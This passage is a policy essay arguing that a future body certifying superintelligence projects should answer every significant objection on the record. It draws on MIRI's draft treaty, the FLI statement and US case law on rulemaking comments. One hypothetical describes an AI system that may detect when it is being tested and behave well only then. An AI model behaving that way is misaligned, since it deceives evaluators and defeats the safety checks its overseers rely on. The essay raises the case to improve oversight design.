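# Requiring a Certifying Body to Answer Every Significant Objection on the Record

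## Where the proposal comes from and what it would require

A duty to respond requires a body that makes public decisions to publish a reasoned answer to each significant objection, either before a decision or together with it. US agencies work under a version of this duty when they write regulations, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, publishes its authors' replies to reviewers. The proposal would place the same duty on a certifying body, meaning the agency, panel or private organisation that would one day declare a superintelligence project safe enough to go ahead. That declaration is the certificate. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

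Such a certificate would matter under a prohibition that can be lifted once certain conditions are met. The best-known call for one is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit think tank, released on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The institute has published two different counts of the signatures. The statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of its open letters, which includes an item from March 2026, appears to show 134,015. The lower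 count is probably older, so the higher one is probably the better guide to the current total.

Waiting for scientists to agree seems popular. In a US poll that the institute ran alongside the launch, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The figure comes from the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. In the same release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, the effect of the call depends almost entirely on how anyone would establish that the measures are adequate.

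The sentence doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how to treat dissent. A "broad" consensus presumably allows some dissenters, but it is unclear how many, or whether their reasons matter. A headcount gives the same weight to a scientist who is generally uneasy as to one who has found a specific flaw in the safety evidence, even though the second can be right when thousands disagree.

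Politicians have taken up the prohibition itself. The campaigner Andrea Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced legislation in the United States. In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems with advanced hacking skills, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Such a body would be an obvious candidate to certify a superintelligence, although certification is a different job from setting containment standards.

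### How a halt would end under MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much fuller proposal, a draft treaty with commentary titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training a model) and would require inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the technical work.

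The treaty would have unlimited duration. Its articles on revision and withdrawal contain no test that a project must pass before the halt ends. The halt would end through an amendment, which takes effect once the members of the Executive Council agree on it. The Council must send the proposed text to all member states with its rationale and expected effects. Other states may submit recommendations, which the Council must consider but may decline without replying. A review conference, open to all members, would meet every three years.

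So Washington and Beijing could agree to end the halt on any showing that satisfied them both. *Article III* of an earlier treaty draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave overall policy to a conference of all the parties, which also elected the council. MIRI's team chose the narrower arrangement on purpose. In the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that the treaty stays more responsive and flexible when fewer parties have to approve a change.

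Scher and colleagues suggest what the showing should be but call the details open to debate. The conditions for lifting restrictions might include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. Here again, no one is appointed to determine whether a consensus exists. But the team expects a halt to last perhaps decades, and wrote the draft mainly to show how one could start and hold.

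Three other provisions bear on a future certifier.

- The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A certifier using that definition could not pass a project because its system was too weak to do the damage. It would have to satisfy itself that a system with the power to do it would not.
- The halt could also loosen by degrees. The Technical Body can change the training thresholds and authorise exceptions for activities that its Director-General deems safe, so long as no Council member vetoes them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same division: the Technical Body updates definitions and methods, while fundamental changes need an amendment. A duty to respond that applied only to one grand final certificate would miss all the smaller steps towards it.
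- A state that takes military or cyber action against a suspected superintelligence project has to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The draft has no matching requirement of public reasons for ending the halt.

### The duty in five steps

The duty to respond is an attempt to supply the missing rule for dissent. As a procedure it would run like this:

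1. The certifying body publishes the certificate it proposes to issue, with the evidence for it.
2. It invites objections.
3. It sorts the significant objections from the rest.
4. It answers each significant objection with reasons and states what it changed.
5. Someone outside the body checks the answers.

The designers of this duty would have a choice to make at every step, and some choices would leave it nearly worthless. Suppose a company's certificate rests on months of tests in which its system behaved well, and an engineer objects that the system could detect when it was being tested.

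The engineer can make that objection only after seeing how the tests ran. MIRI's draft would keep the details of the Technical Body's own model tests secret unless the Director-General thinks releasing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Secrecy is reasonable to a degree, because the evidence that a superintelligence is safe could include much of the information needed to build one. A workable compromise is to publish a summary and give full access to a group of cleared reviewers. The drawback is that everyone else has to rely on whoever clears the reviewers.

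The proposal would also need to specify who may object. The Statement's first condition is about scientists, which suggests a list of qualified experts, while its second is about the public, which suggests letting anyone object. Accepting objections from anyone would include the unknown engineer who happens to be right, but it would also bring in an enormous number of submissions. A restricted list is easier to manage, but it gives the people who draw it up a large say in what the "consensus" turns out to be. The length of the period for objections also matters, because two weeks would not be long enough to rerun a serious experiment.

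Under a usable definition, an objection is significant if it is specific, is relevant to the decision and would, if correct, call for a different decision. The engineer's objection meets this definition. A letter calling superintelligence an act of hubris does not, because it is not specific, although a million such letters would bear on public buy-in. Because the sorter must assume the objection is correct, the body cannot throw out a criticism at this stage merely because it disagrees. But a body that sorts its own critics' objections can still easily avoid an awkward one by ruling it outside its mandate, which sociologists of science call boundary work. To guard against this, the designers could make the body publish every objection it set aside, with a reason, or let objectors appeal. They could also treat an objection as significant automatically once a certain number of qualified scientists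 endorse it.

The body might rebut the engineer with results from tests that the system could not have recognised as tests. It might also run new tests, or narrow the certificate to uses where the problem does not arise. Or it might concede that it cannot exclude the possibility and explain why it would certify anyway, which is the most uncomfortable answer to write but probably the most useful to readers. Because the body must state what changed, outsiders can also count how often objections led to changes. If it answers hundreds of objections and alters nothing, either its first draft was very good or it did not take the objections seriously, and readers can judge which from the exchanges.

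The designers must decide who checks the answers. Courts do this in US rulemaking, and the IPCC uses review editors, scientists who did not write the chapter. A judge is independent of the company but may be unable to tell a good technical answer from a fluent one, while the scientists who can tell may have worked for the company or its rivals. The designers must also decide how thorough the check should be, because confirming that an answer exists is far easier than confirming that it is good. MIRI's draft has no outside checker for decisions of the Council, which would both adopt the amendments and rule on disputes about compliance.

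The last choice is what happens when a significant objection goes unanswered. The checker could publish a note of the omission, send the certificate back for more work while leaving it in force, or suspend it until the answer arrives. For an ordinary regulation, leaving it in force during the extra work is often tolerable. For a superintelligence project, suspension looks like the only option worth having, because the project could otherwise build the system before answering the objection, and if the engineer turned out to be right, it might be too late to correct the mistake.

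The certifying body could answer every objection, reject them all and still issue the certificate. Objectors would get reasons but no power to block the decision. By contrast, each member of MIRI's Executive Council could veto a decision of the Technical Body, and the article that creates the veto does not require them to explain it. The duty to answer objections would expose the certifier's reasoning to criticism, but it could not establish that a consensus exists. Most of the field could remain unconvinced even if every objection had been answered, so somebody would still have to judge whether the Statement's first condition had been met.

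### Being trusted and deserving trust

Answering every significant objection on the record could be worth the work if it made the certificate more trustworthy or harder to overturn in court.

"Trustworthy" can blur the difference between a certificate that people believe and one that deserves their trust. A certificate deserves trust when the body would have been unlikely to issue it for a dangerous project. Probability makes this more exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certifying body passes 90% of safe projects and 30% of dangerous ones. Its certificate then multiplies the odds that a project is safe by 90/30, or three. If the duty to answer objections exposed enough errors to cut the 30% to 10%, without changing the 90%, the multiplier would rise to nine. If the duty instead reduced approvals of safe and dangerous projects by the same proportion, the multiplier would stay at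 three, even if the body looked stricter.

Public belief can change without either percentage changing. Long, courteous replies might reassure people even if none of them had uncovered an error. A frank record of remaining doubts might also make people distrust a sound certificate. If MIRI's staff are even roughly right about the stakes, the first failure is much worse, because a trusted certificate for a dangerous project would remove the last obstacle to building it.

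Surveys and experiments can show whether people believe a decision more after reading answers to its critics, but greater belief doesn't show that the decision was sound. Useful evidence on soundness comes from past safety findings where an objection later proved correct, records of whether review comments changed the reviewed text, and experiments on whether people judge better when they have to justify themselves.

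The claim about courts needs data on how often judges overturn decisions and on what grounds. It is not obvious, because good answers give a judge reasons to uphold a certificate, but the duty also gives challengers a new ground for a lawsuit whenever the body misses a significant objection. A victory in court would be fairly weak evidence of safety, since a judge can find the body's reasoning adequate even when the system is dangerous. The claim also assumes that a court has jurisdiction, which is probably true for a national agency but probably not for a council of two governments acting under a treaty.

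Neither the Statement nor the MIRI draft's provisions on amendment contain a duty to respond to objections. No body has ever certified a superintelligence, so the case for such a duty rests on analogy with other institutions that have had to answer their critics in writing. The analogy is weakest on the consequences of error, because a regulator who sets a pollution limit too high can usually lower it later, while a body that wrongly certified a superintelligence might not be able to correct its mistake.

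## How US law came to require answers to significant comments

Judges did more than legislators to make US agencies answer their critics. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) of 1946 sets out the ordinary procedure for writing regulations, now codified at 5 U.S.C. § 553. An agency publishes a notice of the rule it proposes and gives interested people a chance to submit data, views or arguments. After "consideration of the relevant matter presented", it issues the final rule with "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. The text does not require the agency to reply to comments, so an agency could comply by considering every comment, rejecting them all and publishing a two-paragraph statement with the rule.

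Section 706, the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011) provision for judges, doesn't mention replies either. It requires a court to set aside an agency's action if the action is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or if the agency skipped a procedure that the law requires. The court must also take account of "prejudicial error", which in practice means that a harmless mistake should not invalidate a rule. Section 553 also exempts military and foreign affairs functions altogether, and a government that treated a superintelligence project as a matter of defence or diplomacy could try to claim that exemption for the certificate.

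In August 1977, Congress added section 307(d) to the Clean Air Act (U.S. Code, *Administrative proceedings and judicial review*, 2015). It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue certain rules together with "a response to each of the significant comments, criticisms, and new data" submitted. The EPA must open a public file, the docket, by the day it proposes the rule, and summarise the data and methods behind the proposal. If the proposal departs in an important respect from what the National Academy of Sciences or the EPA's own scientific review committee recommended, the agency must explain why. It may not base the final rule on data outside the docket.

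In exchange, challengers can take an objection to court only if someone raised it with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period, unless that was impracticable or the grounds arose later, in which case they must first ask the EPA to reconsider. A judge can also cancel a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without the error. A legislature that wanted to give a certifying body a duty to respond would do better to start from this statute than from the APA, because this statute puts the duty, the record and the terms of enforcement in one place.

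### How judges built the duty

The need for replies became pressing in the 1960s and 1970s, when agencies began to make much of their policy through general rules. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that courts treated answering comments as part of reasoned decision-making, so they saw no need to find a separate command in the statute. Instead, they mostly expanded what the statute's "concise general statement" had to contain. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulations, wrote that it expected the statement to show which major policy issues the comments had raised and why the agency reacted as it did.

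The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) turned this expectation into a working rule. Cement manufacturers had challenged the EPA's emission limits for new plants. They had received the test results behind the limits too late to use them properly, and the EPA had then failed to answer their criticism of the testing methods. Judge Leventhal held that an agency must disclose the scientific data it relies on in time for people to criticise it, and must respond to that criticism. He added that a comment had to cross "a threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency's failure to answer it mattered.

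Disclosure and reply depend on each other, since test records would be of little use to the engineer if the certifying body could ignore what she found in them. In the cement case, the D.C. Circuit sent the limits back to the EPA, which reconsidered and clarified its reasoning. The court then upheld the limits in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

Two 1977 decisions extended the duty beyond air pollution. In *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, the D.C. Circuit decided fifteen combined cases against four orders that limited what cable and subscription television could show for a fee. The court reasoned that an opportunity to comment means little if the agency need not respond to significant points, and in footnote 58 it set out which points are significant.

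In the same year, the federal appeals court in New York decided United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products. The Food and Drug Administration had required processors of smoked fish to heat it enough to prevent botulism. Commenters warned that this much heat would ruin some fish and put whitefish processors out of business. The agency did not answer them, and the court refused to enforce the rule against the company's whitefish. The judges wrote that an agency could not leave "vital questions" completely unanswered when comments "of cogent materiality" had raised them. The unanswered objection was that a safety rule was too strict, and a duty to respond protects such objections as readily as warnings of danger. If the duty also applied when a certifying body refused a certificate, the developer could use it to fight the refusal.

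A year later, the Supreme Court seemed to threaten the duty to respond when it told lower courts, in the nuclear power case *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, not to impose procedures that have no source in a statute or regulation. The duty survived, partly because judges had presented it as a test of whether a decision was reasonable, not as an extra procedural step. The Supreme Court also relied on *Portland Cement*'s language about materiality in the same opinion.

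The Supreme Court gave the test of reasonableness its lasting form in 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm. Car-safety regulators had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering a rule that required airbags alone. The Court rejected the decision, holding that an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, and cannot ignore "an important aspect of the problem". Lawyers call this hard-look review. The Court still applied the same words in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). A well-argued comment makes it hard for an agency to claim later that it could not have known an aspect was important.

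The Supreme Court did not endorse the duty as a procedure until 2015, when all the justices agreed in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association that, under the APA, an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The sentence was a dictum, a remark that the court did not need for its decision, because the case was about whether an agency must take comments before it changes its interpretation of its own regulation. The court did not explain the remark, and Levin calls its manner "rather casual". The remark still changed the duty from a ground on which an agency might lose a lawsuit into a normal step in writing rules, including rules that nobody is likely to challenge.

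### Which comments need an answer

Under the test in footnote 58, a comment is significant if it is relevant to the decision and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. The agency can ignore comments that are "purely speculative" and give no factual or policy basis. Levin adds that courts also let agencies ignore points that are too obscure to follow or buried in a long piece of advocacy.

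An agency must do more than acknowledge a significant comment. Courts may once have accepted an agency's bare assurance that it had considered everything, but in 2003 the D.C. Circuit struck down a farm credit rule because the agency had only noted that a letter "mentioned" certain legal authorities, without analysing the letter's arguments. An agency can answer an issue once for everyone who raised it instead of replying to each person, and often it doesn't name them.

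The test can be hard to apply. Two appeals courts disagreed about the same comment on a tax regulation. The regulation set the terms on which landowners could claim a deduction for permanently giving up the right to develop their land. Under those terms, if a later event made conservation impossible, the land would have to be sold and the charity holding the restriction would receive a share of the proceeds. The New York Landmarks Conservancy warned the Treasury that this arrangement might discourage donors. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit held that the Treasury's response was too cursory. In 2022 the Sixth Circuit held that the comment had not required a response, because it did not explain how the arrangement would discourage donors. Both courts spent several pages on the question, and Levin does not find it obvious which was right.

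One problem is that judges don't always keep to the assumption that the objection is correct. Levin finds that in many cases the outcome seems to depend on how persuasive the judge considers the neglected comment. A weak-looking objection can therefore fail the test of significance when it should have passed and then received a short, convincing refutation.

Legal scholars have proposed other tests for which comments an agency must answer. Daniel Deacon would ask whether the comment might possibly have changed the agency's mind. Levin thinks this test is too easy to meet, since a court could hardly ever rule the possibility out, and officials know their own minds better than judges do. He would ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of the comment. Levin's test seems sensible for ordinary regulations, but Deacon's looks better for a superintelligence certificate,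 because answering a few hundred unnecessary objections would take some staff time, while wrongly dismissing one sound objection could do harm far greater than the benefit of any regulation.

### Why the answer has to come with the decision

An agency that overlooked an objection usually cannot fix the problem by having its lawyers answer the objection in court. The rule comes from Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery (1943). The Commission had stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation, and had based the order on principles from earlier court rulings. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. It refused to consider whether a better reason might, because it could uphold the order only on the grounds the Commission had relied on.

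The Commission then reached the same result with reasons drawn from its own expertise, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. So an agency that loses for lack of an explanation may still get its way. The rule exists to make the officials who hold the power do the reasoning while they can still change their minds. If lawyers could fill in the answers afterwards, an agency could ignore every objection, wait to see which ones reached court, and then pay someone to find replies to those. That would defeat most of the purpose of a duty meant to catch errors in a safety case.

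US law does let an agency act first and answer comments later if it has good cause to skip the comment period, for example because a rule is urgent. The agency can issue an interim rule, take comments on it and then replace it with a final one. Three departments did this with a religious exemption from the rules on insurance for contraception, and changed nothing in response to the comments. A lower court held that they had not kept an open mind, but the Supreme Court reversed in Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania (2020) because the APA does not require open-mindedness.

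Levin broadly accepts the practice, provided the agency answers the later comments properly. The legal scholars Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson object that agencies become more committed to a rule the further they get with it. Their objection is especially strong for superintelligence, because the developer could finish the system in the meantime.

### Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency

The most important recent case about unanswered comments arose from the EPA's decision in 2015 to tighten its limit on ozone in the air from 75 to 70 parts per billion. Each state then had to submit a plan for meeting the limit. Because wind carries pollution across state lines, the plan also had to stop the state's emissions from contributing significantly to its neighbours' ozone. If a state's plan falls short, the EPA must impose a federal one. In 2022 the EPA proposed to reject the plans of 23 states,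 and before it had finished rejecting them, it proposed a single federal plan for all 23.

The federal plan targeted nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. The EPA calculated what various pollution controls cost per ton of emissions removed, estimated how much they would improve the air in downwind states, and looked for the point at which spending more would achieve very little. It called this point the "knee in the curve". Power plants and factories in every covered state would have to adopt the controls whose cost per ton fell below that point.

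Many commenters thought the rejections of the state plans were unlawful. If they were right, some states would drop out of the federal plan. In a comment whose meaning became central to the later dispute, the Air Stewardship Coalition wrote that if the EPA ended up treating the state plans differently, "it would be required to conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution" and to take comments on the results. A cement trade association wrote almost the same thing.

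When the EPA issued the final plan in 2023, courts had already suspended its rejections for four states. The EPA added a severability clause to keep the plan in force in the remaining states if any dropped out, citing public health benefits and people's need to plan ahead. It did not explain whether the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states. Further court orders eventually prevented the plan from applying to 12 of its 23 states. Those 12 accounted for over 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

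On 27 June 2024 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to stay the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, so the EPA could not enforce it against them while their lawsuit continued. Writing for the majority, Justice Gorsuch reasoned that the severability clause showed the EPA had seen the problem, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". He accepted that the agency did not have to analyse every possible combination of states, but held that it did have to explain why the plan would remain cost-effective with only some of them. At the hearing the government's lawyer could not say with certainty that the analysis would have produced the same result for a single state, for example.

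The EPA published its answer before the ruling. On 4 April 2024, six weeks after the hearing, it denied petitions to reconsider the plan and explained that the number of states had never mattered. It had set each limit by what each type of plant could achieve at a reasonable cost, and a boiler in Ohio can achieve the same thing whether or not Texas takes part. The majority declined to consider this explanation because the Clean Air Act confines judges to the record as it stood when the EPA issued the rule. In this respect, the Act makes the Chenery principle part of the statute.

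Justice Barrett, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, thought the challengers would probably lose. She thought nobody had raised the objection with "reasonable specificity". The Coalition's sentence came in a section that criticised the EPA for drafting the federal plan before it had finished rejecting the state ones, and the EPA had answered that it had to start early to meet a legal deadline. No commenter had written that the knee in the curve would move if states left. She found it hard to believe that one unexplained sentence, among thousands of pages, had given the EPA fair notice.

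Barrett also thought that a careful reader could find the answer in the rule and its supporting documents. The EPA had used nationwide data to set its limits. When some commenters asked it to use data from the covered states alone, it explained why the larger set was better. It had received hundreds of comments and had written nearly 1,100 pages of responses. Barrett argued that any mistake the EPA had made was probably harmless. The challengers' own lawyer had conceded that the cost threshold might have been the same, or higher, with fewer states.

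The two sides differed on what kind of error a missing answer is. If it is a procedural error, the Clean Air Act lets a court cancel the rule only when a proper answer would probably have changed the rule significantly, and this plan would very likely have survived. If a missing answer makes the rule itself arbitrary, that condition may not apply. Gorsuch leaned towards the second view but did not decide the question because the government had not argued it. A law requiring a certifying body to answer objections would have to choose between the two views. Excusing a missing answer as harmless would be risky for a superintelligence certificate, because judges would have to predict the outcome of an analysis that nobody had done.

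Barrett seems to have had the better argument about fair notice. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, also found her opinion more convincing, though it did not claim to know the record well enough to be sure of the result. The case also gives some support to the worry that judges will misjudge technical disputes, since Gorsuch's opinion, as first issued, repeatedly called the pollutant nitrous oxide instead of nitrogen oxides.

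The majority predicted only that the challengers were likely to win, without finding that the EPA's plan was wrong or making a final judgment that it was unlawful. But its prediction was enough to suspend the plan for the challengers, and Barrett expected the suspension to leave much of the pollution uncontrolled for several years. The explanation the EPA produced in April could have gone into the final rule a year earlier with little extra work, if someone at the agency had recognised that it was needed.

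### The dispute over the duty's legal basis

Critics of the duty argue that the text of the APA requires an agency to consider comments but not to answer them, and that Vermont Yankee forbids courts to add procedures. The Clean Air Act strengthens this argument because it shows that Congress knew how to require responses when it wanted them. Kovacs (2018) discusses the modern treatment of the "concise general statement" under the heading of exceeding the APA's scope, alongside court-made rules on the rulemaking record, data disclosure and private contacts with officials.

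The most influential critic, Brett Kavanaugh, is now on the Supreme Court. As a D.C. Circuit judge in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), he objected to his colleagues' reliance on *Portland Cement*. He thought the doctrine misread the APA and would complicate regulators' work. Levin describes the opinion as aimed at the requirement to disclose data, not the requirement to answer comments. But the APA states neither requirement explicitly, so anyone who rejects the first for that reason will find it fairly hard to justify keeping the second.

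The usual defence is that courts could not enforce a duty to consider comments without a duty to answer them. A judge can't observe what an official considered, but can read a reply and tell whether its writer understood the objection. Levin adds that courts have long treated the APA as a framework to build on and have rarely read it word by word. Congress put similar duties into the Regulatory Flexibility Act and the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, and the latest model law for the states includes one. The American Bar Association has supported adding the duty to section 553 since 1981, but this gives the defenders limited help, because an amendment would hardly be necessary if the section already contained the duty.

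Defenders also argue that requiring answers to comments keeps agencies from wasting effort on issues that nobody cares about. In 2011 the House of Representatives passed a bill, which never became law, that would have made agencies discuss a fixed list of considerations for every rule. A section of the Bar Association replied that commenters already have every incentive to raise the issues that matter. Relying on commenters would help a certifying body, since nobody can write a complete checklist for a technology that doesn't yet exist. But it works only if informed critics can see the evidence. If everyone with access to a superintelligence project works for the developer, important objections may never be raised.

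The critics are probably right about what the 1946 statute meant, but they are unlikely to win in court. In 2022 Justices Alito, Thomas, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the Perez sentence in a dissent about a vaccination rule, although all four usually stress statutory text. At least four appeals courts have applied it without hesitation. In March 2025 Levin doubted that Kavanaugh could attract much support if he questioned the duty. In *Ohio* Kavanaugh joined the majority that faulted the EPA for failing to answer an objection, although that case fell under the Clean Air Act, which states the duty explicitly. Notice & Comment described the ruling as a sign that the court's conservatives do not intend to relax hard-look review by much.

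A certifying body could avoid the dispute if the law that created it stated in full both the duty to answer significant objections and the duty to disclose data. The duty to disclose data has the weaker legal basis.

### A record to defend and a ground of attack

An agency that has considered the objections can use its answers to defend its decision in court. Judges generally defer to agency scientists on technical questions, but only if the agency has given some reasoning. Even a badly flawed response can be enough. In one Sierra Club lawsuit, whose opinion is on FindLaw, the EPA had stated that no commenter criticised certain changes to its quality checks on air monitoring. The agency conceded that this was untrue. The D.C. Circuit upheld the changes anyway, because the Sierra Club had not shown that the EPA overlooked anything relevant. Herz, a law professor who reviewed a year of such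 cases in about 2003, described one in which an agency had lost four commenters' submissions. The court called the error harmless because other people had made the same points. Herz observed that complaints about unanswered comments usually fail.

A company challenging an agency's decision in court can generally rely on an objection that somebody else submitted, even if it never commented on that issue itself. Its lawyers can therefore search the whole file after the decision for any point the agency failed to answer. Barrett complained that something like this had happened in *Ohio*, where some of the comments the majority relied on had first appeared in the challengers' reply briefs and the court had found others itself. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-funded groups can also prepare for a challenge by bombarding an agency with comments. The agency's natural defence is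 to write longer and more cautious responses, which takes time and makes the few important answers harder for others to find.

The right to sue is also unevenly distributed. An agency owes its answers to the public at large, and Levin concludes from the case law that a person whose comment it ignored probably cannot sue on that basis alone. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that is "actual or imminent" and not conjectural. A developer that loses a certificate can point to its lost investment. The engineer who objected to the tests would have to persuade a judge that an unprecedented catastrophe, from a system that does not yet exist, is imminent enough to count. Unless the law gave objectors their own right to sue, a company contesting a refusal could find the duty easier to enforce than a critic contesting an approval would.

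## What counts as an adequate answer when experts disagree, and who is bound

A critic who gets into court still has to show that the certifying body's answer was inadequate. This is hard in a scientific dispute, because the judge asks only whether the body dealt with the objection and had a rational reason for rejecting it.

The Supreme Court took the most deferential position in a case about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drawn up a table of the environmental effects of making and disposing of reactor fuel, to use in licensing plants. It assumed that certain wastes would release nothing harmful once in permanent storage, though no such storage existed yet. McChesney's *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (1983) recounts that Judge Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit faulted the Commission for not letting its licensing boards consider how uncertain this was. The Supreme Court reversed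 without dissent. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), Justice O'Connor reasoned that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally defer the most.

The Commission had other points in its favour. It had openly admitted the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and made other figures in the table deliberately pessimistic to compensate. A certificate for a superintelligence would depend much more on its central prediction, so objectors could fairly argue that *Baltimore Gas* does not cover it. Most judges would probably apply the case anyway, so courts would review the hardest scientific predictions least closely.

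Six years later, in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, the Court considered what an agency should do when experts disagree. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam at Elk Creek in Oregon. Opponents wanted the Corps to add to its environmental study, citing a memorandum by state biologists that predicted harm to fish and a soil survey suggesting that the water downstream would be muddier than the Corps expected. Justice Stevens accepted that the Corps would have had to do so if all this information had been new and accurate. But the Corps had examined the information and concluded that it exaggerated the danger. The Court held that an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge would have found the other side more persuasive.

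Under *Marsh*, the choice of experts matters nearly as much as the answers they write. A court would probably still consider the certifying body's staff qualified even if the body had recruited them mainly from the developer.

### Ethylene oxide and a 3,000-fold disagreement

The D.C. Circuit applied this deference to an unusually large disagreement in 2024. In 2020 the EPA had tightened emission limits for certain chemical plants, mainly because of ethylene oxide, a gas used to make antifreeze and plastics. The agency calculated that the most exposed neighbours faced a lifetime cancer risk four times the level it generally considers acceptable. Texas's environmental agency put the risk from the gas about 3,000 times lower than the EPA did. A manufacturer and two trade associations sued.

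Judge Garcia's opinion in *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows what successful answers look like. The EPA had based its estimate on a federal study of workers who sterilised products with the gas. In its model, risk rose steeply at low exposures and more slowly at high ones, while the Texas model was a single shallow line. Texas then ran what it called a reality check, which found that the EPA's model predicted many more deaths from lymphoid cancer among those workers than had occurred.

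This objection looked damaging. The EPA replied that workers tend to be healthier than the general population, so fewer of them should be expected to die. Texas had reduced the expected deaths by 15 to 16% for this effect, but the data suggested a reduction of 22 to 28%. The challengers did not address that reply in their briefs, and the court found it adequate. The court did not examine in its opinion whether the larger adjustment would close the whole gap. The EPA also found a fault in a graph that Texas had adjusted to make its own model fit better. Read literally, the graph implied that a person with no additional exposure had twice their baseline risk of cancer.

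Texas finished its assessment after the comment period closed. The EPA reopened the question, took comments on the Texas model and explained why it rejected the model. This weighed heavily in the EPA's favor because the challengers could not name an issue they had raised that the EPA had failed to answer. The court gave the EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on the other issues, but acknowledged that the challengers' approach might have advantages.

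Some of the objections failed for procedural rather than scientific reasons. The court would not consider arguments that the challengers had put in footnotes or saved for their last brief. It also declined to consider a criticism of the EPA's breast cancer evidence because only Texas, which was not a party to the case, had raised it. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality maintained in its *Final Brief of Amicus Curiae in Supp. of Petitioners* (2024) that its own peer-reviewed assessment "accurately predicts" the risk, but the judges never decided whether it does.

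If the EPA had adopted the Texas figure and defended it as carefully, the same court might well have upheld that too. This may soon matter, because in March 2026 the EPA proposed to reconsider a separate 2024 rule on ethylene oxide from sterilisation plants. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) argue that going ahead would be arbitrary.

Deference on science does not extend to the meaning of a statute. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. Agencies still get deference on facts, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference* (2024) reads *Huntsman* as confirmation of this. Suppose a law allowed a certificate only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that a system was controllable. A judge would decide independently what "broad" and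 "consensus" mean, then largely defer to the certifying body on whether the evidence met that definition. Congress could therefore make judicial review much stricter by defining consensus precisely, for example as the agreement of a stated share of a named group of scientists.

Courts do sometimes reject an agency's scientific judgment. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's use of a standard air-pollution model for a chemical that did not behave as the model assumed. A judge could see the mismatch without being a chemist. Objectors to a certificate would have their best chance with mistakes like this, such as tests run on a different version of the system from the one certified.

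### What happened to the rule on opposing views

Environmental law used to have a rule close to the one the proposal needs. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 required the agency to discuss in its final study "any responsible opposing view" that the draft had not dealt with adequately, and to give its response.

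The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, enforced the rule in *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Forest Service* (2003). The Forest Service had written guidelines for managing the habitat of the northern goshawk, a bird of prey, in the Southwest, and it assumed that the bird can live in many kinds of forest. State and federal wildlife officials thought the bird depended on mature forest with a closed canopy. The court held that the Service had broken the law by failing to disclose and discuss the officials' view in its final study. The court did not have to decide which view was correct. The rule put the dissent in the document that officials and the public would read, where it was harder to overlook than in a separate file of a thousand replies.

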